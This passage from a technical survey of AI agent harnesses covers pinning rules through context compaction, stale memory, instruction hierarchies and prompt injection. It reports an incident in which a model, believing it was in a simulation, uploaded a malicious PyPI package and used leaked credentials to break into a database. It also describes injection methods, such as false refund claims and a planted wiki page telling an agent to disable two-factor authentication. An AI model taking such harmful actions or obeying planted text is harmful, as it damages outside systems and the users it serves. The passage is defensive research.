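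Wang and colleagues found something similar with 126 rules taken from real bug reports. No method kept more than 29% of the rules, yet the model still chose the permitted option in 80–86% of cases, about 8 to 17 points below its score with the rule restored. Many real rules require what a sensible agent would do anyway. Chen's 30% is best read as the risk when a request directly conflicts with a rule soon after a tight compaction. The risk in a typical session is much lower, but rules about deleting emails or spending money exist for such conflicts.

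### Pinning

The obvious remedy is to keep rules out of the summary altogether. Pinning, as Chen describes it, works as follows:

1. The harness copies each rule into a separate buffer.
2. When it compacts the history, it leaves the buffer alone.
3. It inserts the rules word for word after the new summary.
4. It checks that the resulting context still contains every rule.

With pinning, none of the seven models broke a rule. The pinned text took about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. Pinning also didn't make the agents refuse too often. They completed 99% of permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague inside the company, compared with 90% when the rule was in an uncompacted history. Adding 15 irrelevant rules to the pinned text did no harm.

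Copying a constraint word for word also prevents the summary from changing its meaning, as happened in 15 of the failed runs that Min and Chen examined. Asking the summariser more firmly to keep constraints helps less than copying them. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence to Anthropic's prompt telling the summariser to preserve every lasting rule, survival in the long chats rose from 1% to 25% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% for Qwen3.

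### Where pinning fails

Pinning can protect only instructions that the harness identifies as rules. An extractor, a 9-billion-parameter model, builds the separate list in the table above by reading each user message as it arrives. It also receives the assistant's previous message, so it can interpret phrases like "do that from now on". It checks whether an instruction would still apply if the user raised an unrelated topic several turns later. If so, it adds a one-sentence version to the list, with a short quotation as evidence. The harness places the list after each summary.

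The extractor caught 93% of the rules on average, but only 88% of those about what the agent may do, which include the ones most likely to prevent damage. It is instructed to discard uncertain cases. It also reads only what the user writes, so it would miss a rule in a policy document that the agent opened. Chen also leaves out rules that nobody has stated in a quotable form. For example, a user who has twice corrected the agent for editing a test file may consider the rule obvious without ever having written a sentence that could be pinned.

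Pinned rules can also conflict with newer text. When a message in the recent context claimed the operator's authority and contradicted a pinned rule, violations rose from 0% to 17%. Labelling the rule as one that conversation and tool results can't override only reduced violations to 10%. The agent can't settle such a conflict from the text alone, because a genuine policy change could be worded the same way. It needs a way to know which sources may issue instructions.

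Rules that the user has withdrawn are harder still to handle. Wang and colleagues' extractor adds rules to its list but never removes them. Their 15 test rules include one against asking before running commands and another requiring the agent to wait for approval. If a user gave the first in the morning and the second in the afternoon, both would be on the list, and only their order would show which one still holds. Yue's rule has a related problem after the user approves the deletions. If the next summary drops the approval and the harness restores the rule, the agent will stop and ask again.

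A summary can also keep a permission that someone has since withdrawn. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) compared summaries by two small models with a record of what the agent was allowed to do. False approvals appeared in 0.1% and 1.3% of the summaries, and invented restrictions in 1.2% and 2.4%. In 18 of 42 false approvals, someone had approved the action and then withdrawn the approval earlier in the same history. Replacing the false approvals with neutral text cut forbidden actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48.

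These errors are rare, and the effect of removing them is uncertain because Chu combined the larger set of runs only after seeing the results. Still, they suggest that a harness should pin the current state of each permission, including who granted it and whether it still stands, as well as the original rule. Pinning may not be enough if the summary contradicts the pinned state. When Chu planted a false approval in a summary and added the true permissions after it, the correction only partly overrode the false approval, so the harness would also have to remove the false approval.

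## Detecting and replacing outdated information

Information can become outdated after an agent records it, as when someone withdraws a permission. Age alone doesn't show which information is outdated. A harness that masks all but the latest ten tool results may hide an accurate copy of one file and keep a copy of another that a colleague has since edited.

Information goes out of date in three main ways, and software can notice some more easily than others:

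- A tool result stops matching its source. The agent reads a settings file, and then a developer edits it. Software can detect this by comparing the file with the stored copy.
- A newer fact replaces a stored one. One memory entry says that a cyclist rides for one team, and a later entry names another. Software has to recognise that both entries describe the same fact.
- Other news undermines a belief without mentioning it. A user who cycles to work breaks a leg. Only general knowledge connects the injury to the commute.

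Harnesses and memory stores use five common repairs.

| Repair | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Re-reading | The agent or harness fetches the source again before acting | It costs a step, and the source must still exist |
| Expiry time | The harness stops trusting an entry after a set period | The period is a guess about how fast things change |
| Timestamp | Each entry carries a date for sorting or for the model to read | The date may be wrong, or the model may never see it |
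| Overwriting | The new version replaces the old one | A mistaken match destroys a correct fact |
| Marking as invalid | The store keeps the old version and labels it | The search has to respect the label |

### Files that change after the agent reads them

Some coding agents check whether a file has changed before editing it. OpenDev, the agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, records the time of every read and rejects an edit if the file has changed since. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) also requires the agent to have read the whole file. These checks stop an agent from overwriting someone else's work, but not from using an old copy to answer a question or edit a different file.

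Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, give an example with a small online shop. The agent reads that shipping is free for orders of 100 or more, and someone then lowers the threshold to 50. When a user asks whether an order of 60 qualifies, the agent says no. In their definition, a result oᵢ that the agent got by reading a source R at step i is stale at step j if it is still in the context and

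oᵢ ≠ readⱼ(R),

where readⱼ(R) is what the agent would get by reading the source now. Their system, Concord, looks for this mismatch:

1. When a tool result enters the context, Concord records the file it came from, the lines the agent read and a code computed from the file's contents.
2. When the file changes, Concord finds every tool result that came from it and checks whether the edit touched those lines.
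3. After a small edit, it replaces the old text in the context with the new text. After a large one, it removes the old text and makes the agent read the file again.

In a test of 40 questions, the agent read a file containing a false statement, which the researchers corrected immediately afterwards. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 20 questions correctly without help. A notice that the file had changed raised this only to 26, so the model often answered without looking again. It got 36 right when it had to view the changes before answering. With Concord, it got all 40 right, as did GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

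Across the three models, Concord used 46.4% fewer tokens than making the agent view the changes. The cost saving may be smaller, because replacing an old tool result invalidates the prompt cache after it. The tested version detected only changes made through one editing tool. To detect a developer's edits in another program, it would need notifications from the operating system.

Outdated instruction files are harder to deal with because the agent receives them as instructions. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) studies conflicts such as a file that tells the agent to use one logging method when every existing module uses another. Agents mostly followed the file. Across 40 projects, a one-sentence instruction got them to follow the code in nine out of ten choices, without anyone having to find the outdated line first.

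The harm also depends on whether the agent needs the outdated line. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) tested an old command, an old procedure and an old file location. Agents used the command and the procedure, but none went to the old location, because they found the right file within two calls. The mistakes would be hard to trace from the agents' own explanations, because the agent mentioned the instruction file beforehand in only two of the 133 runs that followed an outdated line.

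### Old and new versions in one memory store

A memory store can contain contradictory entries even if each was correct when it was added. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) gives the example of the cyclist Peter Sagan, who rode for Bora-Hansgrohe and later for TotalEnergies. A question about Sagan's current team resembles the entries for both teams equally, so similarity search does not rank the newer one higher.

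Murshed took 892 facts that changed between 2010 and 2020 from Wikidata, a public database, and used 468 of them for testing. Embedding search returned an old version first for 53% of the questions, and BM25 did so for 59%. Taking the two best matches and putting the more recent one first raised the share of questions with the current version on top from 46.4% to 92.5%.

Murshed then gave two models the top five entries and asked them the question. The table shows how often the current version came first and how often each model answered correctly.

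| What the store returns | Current version first | Qwen 2.5 14B | GLM-4.6 | Qwen, dates shown | GLM, dates shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best matches by similarity | 46.4% | 55.8% | 61.1% | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| The same, top two sorted by date | 92.5% | 32.9% | 67.7% | 95.7% | 94.4% |
| All versions of the fact, newest first | 98.9% | 32.7% | 68.4% | 98.3% | 95.7% |
| As above, but old versions overwritten | 98.9% | 98.3% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 97.2% |

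Sorting by date nearly doubled the number of correct first hits but lowered Qwen's accuracy by 22.9 points. GLM's accuracy rose by 6.6 points, far less than expected from the improvement in search. For 97% of the questions, the five retrieved entries still included both a current and an outdated version.

The last two rows compare policies that return the same first entry for all 468 questions and differ only in the entries below it. Without dates, that difference changed Qwen's score by 65.6 points and GLM's by 29.5. A team that measures only whether the first hit is correct would rate the two policies as equal.

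Showing the year beside each entry closed the gap for Qwen and reduced it to 1.5 points for GLM. With dates, even plain similarity search gave about 96% correct answers, so adding them is a very easy fix where they are reliable. Qwen also seems to have favoured whichever version came last. When Murshed reversed the order of the five entries, the 22.9-point loss from sorting became a 13.9-point gain. Both models are well behind the current frontier, and stronger models may handle undated entries better.

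Sorting the top two matches also works best for facts that have changed only once. For the 45 facts with at least three versions, it put the current version first only 53% of the time.

### Matching a new version to the old one

Overwriting an outdated entry removes the contradiction between it and the new one, but only if the software can identify which entry to replace. When every statement used the full names of people and organisations, exact name matching ranked the current version first for 97.2% of questions. This fell to 16.9% when later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard. A matcher that compared the three-letter sequences in names reached 71.4%, and 83.1% when it also matched the name in the question.

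GLM-4.6 scored only 45.9% when asked whether two statements described the same fact, mostly because it failed to merge entries that belonged together. The comparison is a little unfair because GLM didn't have the list of names that the matching programs used.

Sorting also relies on the statements' dates, while overwriting keeps whatever arrived last. When Murshed scrambled the dates, sorting fell from 92.5% to 48.4% and overwriting was unaffected. When the statements arrived in the wrong order, overwriting fell from 97.2% to 47.2% and sorting was unaffected. Even when an old report arrived late for only a quarter of the facts, overwriting dropped to 72.9%. Overwriting only when the new entry has a later date avoids this problem, but wrong dates can then cause errors. A company that imports old documents in bulk should therefore not assume that the last document to arrive is the current version.

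Marking old versions as invalid was as accurate as overwriting them when the matcher was reliable. Marking them took about twice the space, but it lets someone undo a mistaken match, and some organisations have to keep the history anyway.

Murshed also tested three deployed memory systems, Mem0, Graphiti and LangMem, and reimplemented ERASE, a published method. The test used 150 of the facts, and Qwen 2.5 14B answered the questions without seeing dates. With plain similarity search, it answered 57.3% correctly.

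| System | Intended repair | What went wrong | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0, older release | A model adds, updates or deletes entries | Some updates changed an entry's label but not its text | 72.0% |
| Mem0, newer release | The same | It only added entries, turning 329 statements into 857 | 62.7% |
| Graphiti | It marks old entries as invalid | The default search returned them anyway | 59.3% |
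| LangMem, run by GLM-4.6 | It updates entries in place | It merged versions into histories that named both old and new values | 61.3% |
| ERASE, run by Qwen | It reviews the five nearest entries whenever a statement arrives | It deleted facts that the new statement didn't concern | 86.7% |

Graphiti's own labels were mostly right. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when Murshed put the entries Graphiti had labeled valid first. Which model worked better for managing the store depended on the system. ERASE reached 98.0% with GLM-4.6, while LangMem did better with the smaller Qwen model, at 83.3%.

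This test is small and uses simple, repetitive sentences, but it shows that a product's documentation isn't enough to establish that its repair works. Murshed's simplest check, storing the two statements about Sagan and asking for the current team, immediately exposed the change between the two Mem0 releases.

### News that undermines a belief indirectly

Name matching can't help when the new information never mentions the old fact. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 such cases and hid each in a chat history of up to 150,000 tokens. In some cases, the old and new statements concern the same thing. For example, a user who lived in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In others, the new information affects the old fact indirectly, as with the cyclist's broken leg.

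Each case came with three questions. One was a direct question about whether the old belief still held. Another assumed that it did, such as a request for a maintenance plan for the bicycle the user rides every day. The last mentioned neither statement but required the assistant to act on the new situation, for example to plan the week's commute.

| System | Recognises the change: same subject / indirect | Rejects the false assumption: same subject / indirect | Acts on the change: same subject / indirect |
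|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% |
| LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% |
| CUPMem | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% |

Gemini, the best of the models tested on their own, averaged 55.2% across its six scores. It could usually say that a fact was outdated when asked, but in most cases it accepted the same fact when a question assumed it was still true.

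LightMem, a memory system running on GPT-4o-mini, retrieved the new evidence for 67.8% of the questions that required action, but still failed 78.6% of the questions for which it had that evidence. The problem began earlier, when LightMem stored the new evidence. The old entry was among the three it recalled for comparison in 60.5% of cases, but it judged that only 3.3% of those entries needed an update. Old and new entries therefore both stayed in the store, and the model had to work out which to use while answering.

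CUPMem, which Chao and colleagues built on the same model, makes this decision when the information arrives. It also searches areas of the user's life that the change might affect, so a house move prompts a review of entries about commuting. It then either keeps each old entry, replaces it, marks it as outdated or marks the current state as unknown. This raised the overall score from 8.7% for GPT-4o-mini alone to 68.0%, mostly by recognising changes and rejecting false assumptions. However, CUPMem still acted on the change less often than Gemini did without a memory system.

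Some of the test's answers are debatable. One example treats a desert scorpion in the user's boot as evidence that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user might be travelling. Similarly, a broken leg suspends a cycling habit without ending it, so a system that deletes the entry about cycling would have to relearn it once the leg heals.

### Returning after an absence

An agent that rejoins a task after a pause may face many changes at once. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang et al., 2026) describes an agent that leaves a team when the travel plan is complete. While it is away, the others replace the hotel and the railway changes the departure time. If the harness restores the agent's full memory, the agent may direct people to the wrong hotel. If the harness starts it with an empty memory, the agent also loses the parts of the plan that are still correct.

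TRACE goes through the saved memory when the agent returns:

1. It removes items that the recorded changes explicitly replace or revoke.
2. A model lists events that might undermine the remaining items, and a second check decides whether each one does.
3. Software checks that the agent is authorised to use each item, that the item is still in date and applies to the task, and that it has a recorded source.
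4. TRACE selects enough items to cover the agent's open duties. If it can't, it blocks the return or starts the agent with an empty memory.

TRACE's benefit depends on the kind of change. On the indirect cases from STALE, it scored 52.3% with a Qwen model, against 30.0% for the best simpler policy, and 88.8% with Gemini 3 Flash, against 70.3%. It used about 2.3 times as many tokens as the simpler policies. CUPMem scored higher than TRACE in a smaller comparison, 80.6% against 58.9%, but used four times as many tokens. Where updates were explicit, TRACE gave no consistent advantage. Its score also fell from 73.3% to 43.3% between the shorter and longer absences.

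In another test, TRACE kept 92.6–98.3% of the valid information and rejected 98.4–99.5% of the invalid information. However, a Qwen agent answered 96.4% of the questions correctly with an empty memory, compared with 94.3% with TRACE. The questions evidently depended little on the saved memory, so the result supports the claim that TRACE selects information accurately, but not that it helps the agent.

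### Which memories an agent checks

An agent with many old notes can't check all of them before every decision. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six one-line notes, each linked to its source record, and let them open two records. One note said that a targeted discount had lost customers and that nobody should use it again. In the outdated version of the test, a later record had withdrawn this ban, and the agent would see the withdrawal if it opened the note's source record. Then a competitor cut its prices, which made the discount tempting.

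Six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, opened the record behind the ban in only 20% of episodes and obeyed the outdated ban in 116 of 150 (77%). When the note described the discount without the ban, they opened that record in 67% of episodes. When the experimenter replaced one of their two chosen records with the one that mattered, correct decisions rose from 34 to 145 of 150. The same change raised correct decisions from 92 to 247 of 250 for ten other models.

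So these agents acted on the correction almost every time they saw it, unlike many of the systems in STALE. This is probably because the newer record explicitly withdraws the ban, so the agents don't have to infer anything.

Showing the date of the latest source record beside each note had no measurable benefit. In StaleBench, both versions were in the context, so the agent could tell from the dates which was current. Here the new version was still in the archive, and three of the six notes had a newer record, so the agent couldn't tell from the dates which change affected its decision.

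A one-sentence rule to prefer notes that state a limit on one of the available options worked much better, with agents making the correct decision in all 150 episodes, up from 16. The test suited this rule, because the outdated note was one of only three that stated a limit, and it limited the most tempting option. An agent following the rule would waste its checks if all the stated limits were current and some other fact had changed. The problem also largely disappeared with a bigger budget. Agents that could open four of the six records chose the right one 89% of the time without any rule.

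### When a check is worth an action

Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *ERRAND*, replace such rules of thumb with a calculation. It starts with q, the probability that a stored fact is now false. At each step, a true fact may become false at rate λ, and a false one may become true again at rate μ, as when a closed road reopens. If the agent sees no new evidence for Δ steps, then

q(t + Δ) = q∞ + (q(t) − q∞) · e^(−(λ + μ)Δ), where q∞ = λ / (λ + μ).

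Suppose λ = 0.02 and μ = 0.03. The agent's doubt about the fact, q, then levels off at q∞ = 0.4. If the agent has just confirmed the fact, q starts at 0, reaches 0.4 × (1 − e⁻¹), or about 0.25, after 20 steps, and is about 0.38 after 60. If μ were zero, q would rise towards 1, and the agent would eventually distrust every fact it didn't recheck.

A procedure that depends on several facts becomes doubtful sooner than any one of those facts does. If it needs three independent facts, each with a 25% chance of being false (q = 0.25), the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%.

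The value of checking depends on what the agent would do otherwise. Using the fact brings a gain if it is true and a loss if it is false, and leaving it alone brings neither. Without a check, the agent can expect the better of (1 − q) · gain − q · loss and zero. If it checks first, it uses the fact only when true and can expect (1 − q) · gain. The difference is

value = min(q · loss, (1 − q) · gain).

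If using an outdated fact loses 10 and using a current one gains 5, a check is worth min(2.5, 3.75) = 2.5 when the probability q that the fact is outdated is 0.25. The value peaks at 3.3 when q reaches one third, after about 36 steps. Beyond that point, the agent does better to stop using the fact unless a check confirms it is still current. A check has no value when the agent is already certain whether the fact is outdated.

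ERRAND multiplies this value by how often the agent uses the fact and by how long the answer will stay useful, then divides by the number of actions the check takes. For example, if the value is 2.5, the agent uses the fact once every ten steps and the answer lasts 36 steps, the agent will use it about 3.6 times, so the check is worth 2.5 × 3.6 = 9. If the check takes three actions, that is 3 per action. The agent makes the check only if the result exceeds a threshold, which rises when the budget for checks is tight. The agent also compares stored facts with whatever it happens to see during its tasks, which takes no extra actions.

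Wu and colleagues tested this with a small model, Qwen3-8B, in a simulated world of places, paths and errands. The agent started with 26 correct facts, some of which later changed without notice. Without checking, it succeeded on 85.8% of the steps that used a fact that was still true and 6.3% of the steps that used one that had changed. The table gives success over all relevant steps. Unless noted, policies that checked facts could use at most 12 actions per 100 steps to do so.

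| Policy | Steps spent on checks | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 51.1% |
| Hiding every outdated fact, with perfect knowledge of which they are | 0% | 53.8% |
| Random checks | 10.6% | 60.8% |
| Checks on a fixed schedule | 10.8% | 61.4% |
| Eager rechecking of the most doubtful fact | 12.1% | 61.9% |
| Eager rechecking, no limit | 70.7% | 67.4% |
| ERRAND | 10.9% | 71.9% |

ERRAND beat eager rechecking by 10 points while making slightly fewer checks, and by 4.5 points when eager rechecking had no limit on checks. Without a limit, only 11% of ERRAND's steps were checks. Hiding outdated facts helped very little, even with perfect knowledge of which facts were outdated, because the agent also needs the new values.

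A separate simulation tested expiry times based on published estimates of how long each kind of fact lasts. When facts changed slowly, expiry times did about as well as ERRAND, with success rates of 68.3% and 69.7% respectively. When facts changed ten times as fast, the success rate with expiry times fell to 46.7%, while ERRAND's stayed at 67.5%. Expiry times are therefore a reasonable choice for facts that change at a known, steady rate, but a poor one when the rate may shift.

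The 10-point advantage may not be robust. On the steps where the agent used a stored fact, ERRAND's lead over eager rechecking was only 1.8 points, which could be due to chance. That lead was clearer, at 4.9 points, in a version with more tasks away from the usual routes. With an even smaller model, the overall advantage fell from 10 points to 2.

The simulated worlds also suit the formula because their facts switch between two values, much as it assumes, and a check gives a definite answer once the agent reaches the right place. A real price can take any value, and the web page an agent checks may itself be out of date. A real harness would also have to estimate the gain and loss for each fact. Wu and colleagues tested only facts given to the agent at the start, so it isn't known whether the method would help with notes an agent writes for itself.

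## Ranking sources by authority and reliability

Checking a stored fact against its source helps only if the source is right. For every source it reads, an agent has to judge both whether the source has the authority to give it instructions and whether the source's statements are likely to be true. The word "trust" covers both judgments, which makes them easy to confuse. A railway's website is probably right about train times, but it has no authority to make an agent forward the user's email. The company that runs an agent has the authority to instruct it, but can still be wrong about its own systems. In a set of security tests in 2026, several models were wrongly told in their prompts that they had no internet access, and they went on to break into real systems.

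### The instruction hierarchy

Model makers handle authority with an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of sources in which the higher one wins when instructions conflict. OpenAI's order is system, developer, user and tool, where the developer is whoever built a product on top of the model. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the rule as a filter. Let B₀ be all the responses a model could give, and let Cᵢ be the responses that source i would accept, counting from the top. Then

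Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't.

Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN. If the user asks for the PIN, no response can satisfy both the system message and the user, so the model ignores the request. If the user asks for an answer in French, the model can follow both instructions. If the user asks for both the PIN and an answer in French in one message, the formula, applied to the whole message, would discard the request for French too. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains models to reject only the conflicting part and help with the rest.

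The six-level ranking is central to the Model Spec, in which OpenAI (2025) describes how its models should behave.

| Level | Where the text comes from |
|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Spec, which no message can override |
| System | OpenAI's other rules and its system messages |
| Developer | Developer messages |
| User | User messages |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec that the situation can override |
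| No authority | Tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages |

To find the instructions that apply, the model collects candidates from the Spec and from unquoted text in system, developer and user messages. It then drops any that conflict with higher-level instructions, have been replaced by a later message at the same level, or look like a mistake. Tool results can't supply candidates unless a higher-level instruction delegates authority to them.

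Users often delegate authority to documents that an agent reads. In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks the agent to follow the security procedures on the company wiki, but an attacker has altered the page to include directions to switch off two-factor authentication. The agent should ask the user before switching it off. Instruction files raise the same problem less visibly. Codex gives them the "user" role, so a programmer who opens a stranger's repository may be giving that stranger a user's authority.

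In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command essentially unchanged. OpenAI concedes that its models don't yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

A handful of roles also ranks an agent's many sources only coarsely. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that developers fix the role labels when they train the model, so a harness can't add a level for, say, a colleague who ranks below the user but above a web page. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels, which give the model ten pairs of levels to learn. With k levels there are k(k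 − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 levels would give 190.

Roles also don't determine whether a text is an instruction. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) explains that the same email can be data in one context and carry an instruction in another. Suppose a colleague's email asks for project details. If the user wants a summary of the email, the agent should treat the request only as content to summarize. If the user tells the agent to deal with the email, the agent should act on the request, unless a system rule forbids sharing those details. A rule to ignore every instruction in a tool result would prevent the agent from doing the second task.

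### Training a model to follow the hierarchy

Guo and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, trained GPT-5 Mini on conflicts that a program could grade:

1. A model wrote tasks containing a simple high-priority instruction, such as to output valid JSON, and a short program that checked whether a response obeyed it.
2. During training, an attacker model wrote a lower-priority message meant to make GPT-5 Mini break the rule. It tried the message out, saw the grade and revised it, up to a set number of attempts.
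3. GPT-5 Mini answered the final message several times, and reinforcement learning made the responses that passed the check more likely.

The instructions were deliberately easy, so that a failure would show a problem with priorities rather than ability. A model could score well on such tasks by refusing everything that mentions a password. To prevent this, some tasks contained a harmless request that only looked forbidden, and refusing it counted as a failure. When the researchers left these tasks out, average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the helpfulness score on safety-sensitive conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

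Across 16 tests, the trained model prioritized the right instruction 94.1% of the time, up from 84.1%. Guo and colleagues also offered 127 people bounties for making the models break a rule. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they averaged 33 attempts per task against the original and 52 against the trained model. With a second copy of the trained model checking each response, the success rate was 7.1%.

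After training, the model's science score didn't change, but its win rate in ordinary chats against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%. It also didn't improve at handling conflicts between system and developer messages. An attacker model that the researchers trained against the finished version succeeded more and more often, so the model is likely to follow the hierarchy but isn't guaranteed to. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes how the hierarchy can fail inside a model, which may give a user's unsafe request more weight than the system instruction against it.

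### Prompt injection

A prompt injection is text written to make a model that reads it act against the wishes of its user or operator. It is indirect when the text is in something the agent fetches, such as a web page, an email or a code file. OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance, ranks prompt injection as the top vulnerability of applications built on language models.

Measured resistance depends heavily on the attacks used. Before the hierarchy training, GPT-5 Mini resisted 44% of the attacks in one of OpenAI's internal tests and 88% of those in CyberSecEval 2, a public test. After the training, it resisted 100% and 91%. The internal test used a fixed set of attacks, and people offered bounties, who could adapt their attacks, still found ways to make the same model break its rules.

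*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, November 2026) tested five models in 90 simulated cases of office work, software maintenance and marketplace disputes. Without any defence, attacks succeeded in 17.0% of runs on average: 11.1% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 12.9% with GLM-5, 17.4% with Kimi K2.5, 20.6% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 23.2% with DeepSeek V3.1. These models are well behind the best of late 2026, which may do better. The rates also don't estimate how often attacks succeed in everyday use, because every case required the agent to read the planted text and make the decision that the text was meant to influence.

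### Attacks that give no orders

Many defences look for text that is worded as a command or diverts the agent from its task. An attacker can avoid both by making a false statement about the task itself. In one case, the user asks the agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which allows $899.99. The buyer's evidence contains a claim for $1,074.99. The agent has to read that evidence and issue a refund anyway, so a successful attack changes only the amount.

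Zhang and colleagues therefore define injection by authority. Planted text is an attack if it is meant to influence a decision that its source isn't entitled to determine. If the user had asked only for the buyer's stated reason, the buyer would have been the right source, and a lie about the damage would have been ordinary misinformation. An agent can detect the false refund by looking up the order record, but it would need independent evidence to detect the lie.

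The researchers wrote up to six kinds of attack for each case, all aimed at the same harmful result. The last two columns give the attacks' average success with no defence and with a detector that removes suspicious text from tool results.

| What the text misrepresents | In the refund case | No defence | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | The agent should refund $1,074.99 | 15.0% | 2.4% |
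| The rule for deciding | Policy adds a $175 repair cost | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| The possible actions | The system can't process a smaller refund | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| The consequences | A smaller refund will lead to a chargeback | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The meaning of a record | The $899.99 leaves out a repair allowance | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| The facts | The authorised total is $1,074.99 | 18.6% | 12.1% |

Attacks on the goal, the closest to an open command, were among the easiest to stop. In runs with GLM-5 and Sonnet 4.5, the detector completely removed 78–85% of them, but only 26–34% of the false claims about facts and records. The gap remained when the researchers reworded the attacks to avoid detection. The models also had more trouble recognizing less obvious attacks. When Sonnet 4.5 openly resisted an attack on the goal, it flagged the text as manipulation 69% of the time, but it did so far less often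 when it resisted the least obvious kinds of attack.

Limiting the agent's tools didn't help much either. Progent, which checks each tool call against a policy written for the task, left attack success at 15.4%. The harmful refund uses the same tool as the correct one, and the policy can't include the correct refund amount because the agent finds it only during the task.

### Choosing between conflicting sources

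The refund case also tests how models choose between two sources that disagree. The user had said which source was authoritative, and most runs ended with the right value. When GLM-5 and Sonnet 4.5 openly rejected the planted claim, they cited that source about 99% of the time. It seems sensible for operators to state which record is authoritative for each question, but users did so in every benchmark case, so there are no runs without this instruction for comparison.

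Without such guidance, a model may choose between statements for reasons unrelated to their reliability. The earlier experiments on conflicting and outdated facts suggest that one such reason is whether a statement comes first or last in the context. What the model learned in training can also outweigh a source in its context, as in Gemini's search for the tea.

Agreement between sources is useful evidence, but only if they are independent. Suppose that two sources each give the right answer to a yes-or-no question 80% of the time, and that neither answer was more likely beforehand. If they agree independently, the chance that they are right is

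0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.64 / 0.68, or about 94%.

If one source makes a claim 80% likely to be true, a second source that copied the first leaves it at 80%. The harness therefore has to record where each claim came from before it can count sources. More independent sources can make a claim more likely to be true, but an instruction on a hundred web pages has no more authority than the same instruction on one.

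A record of what the agent read isn't enough either. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between what influenced a decision and what supports it. The buyer's claim may well be the reason an agent refunds $1,074.99, but it doesn't justify the amount.

### When the operator is wrong

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real systems during security tests. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database.

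The prompt had the authority to set the task, but the tool results were better evidence about the network. Anthropic later showed each result on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly identified only about 1% as real, called 72% part of the simulation and didn't address the question for the rest. The comparison isn't quite even, because only the copies were asked directly whether the results were real. But the same model could evidently recognise most of the results as real without the preceding context.

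Anthropic also replayed the run to various points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model decided to upload the package, up to 88% of its answers were yes. That share fell to about 15% by the 250th action and almost zero after the first compaction, then jumped to about 40% after the second. A summary can apparently change what a model treats as true even when the outside world hasn't changed.

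At one point in the run, adding signs that the network was real raised the share of replays in which the model noted this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but the model took the next step towards the upload about as often as before. Explicitly stating that the host was on the public internet prevented the upload by the original route, although in 22% of replays the model then looked for a simulated alternative.

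A message limiting the task to the named systems also stopped the model, but less often as more turns followed it. It worked in 90% of replays when it was the last thing in the context, 55% after one further turn and 40% after three. The message added a new rule, since the original prompts had not defined which systems were in scope. In a simulated version of the incident, newer models (Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1) took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5.

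A model can also avoid harm without working out which source is right. Mowshowitz quotes a root-level rule in OpenAI's revised Spec that a model should treat its side effects as real unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise, even if the description of a task presents the task as a simulation. Under such a rule, a false statement about the network wouldn't have made the upload acceptable, though the rule prevents harm only if the model follows it.

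### Labels that stay with the text

A harness can enforce some of these distinctions in ordinary code. It attaches a label to each item when it arrives, based on the tool or person that supplied it, or on a signature in the case of published documents. Research on secure information flow, which goes back to the 1970s, provides a rule for text made from other text. If T is the trust level of an item, and y was produced from x₁ to xₙ, then

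T(y) = min(T(x₁), T(x₂), …, T(xₙ)).

The rule is strict because once a model has read a hostile page, the page could influence any word the model writes, and software can't tell which words it influenced.

A summary is the hardest case. Suppose a user writes: "Book a hotel in Lisbon for 3–5 March, at most €150 a night. Ask me before paying a deposit." The agent finds a hotel's web page with a price of €140, an account number for deposits, and a claim that the guest has already approved the payment. After compaction, the summary might read: "Book the hotel at €140 a night. The deposit is approved. Next step: transfer it to the hotel's account."

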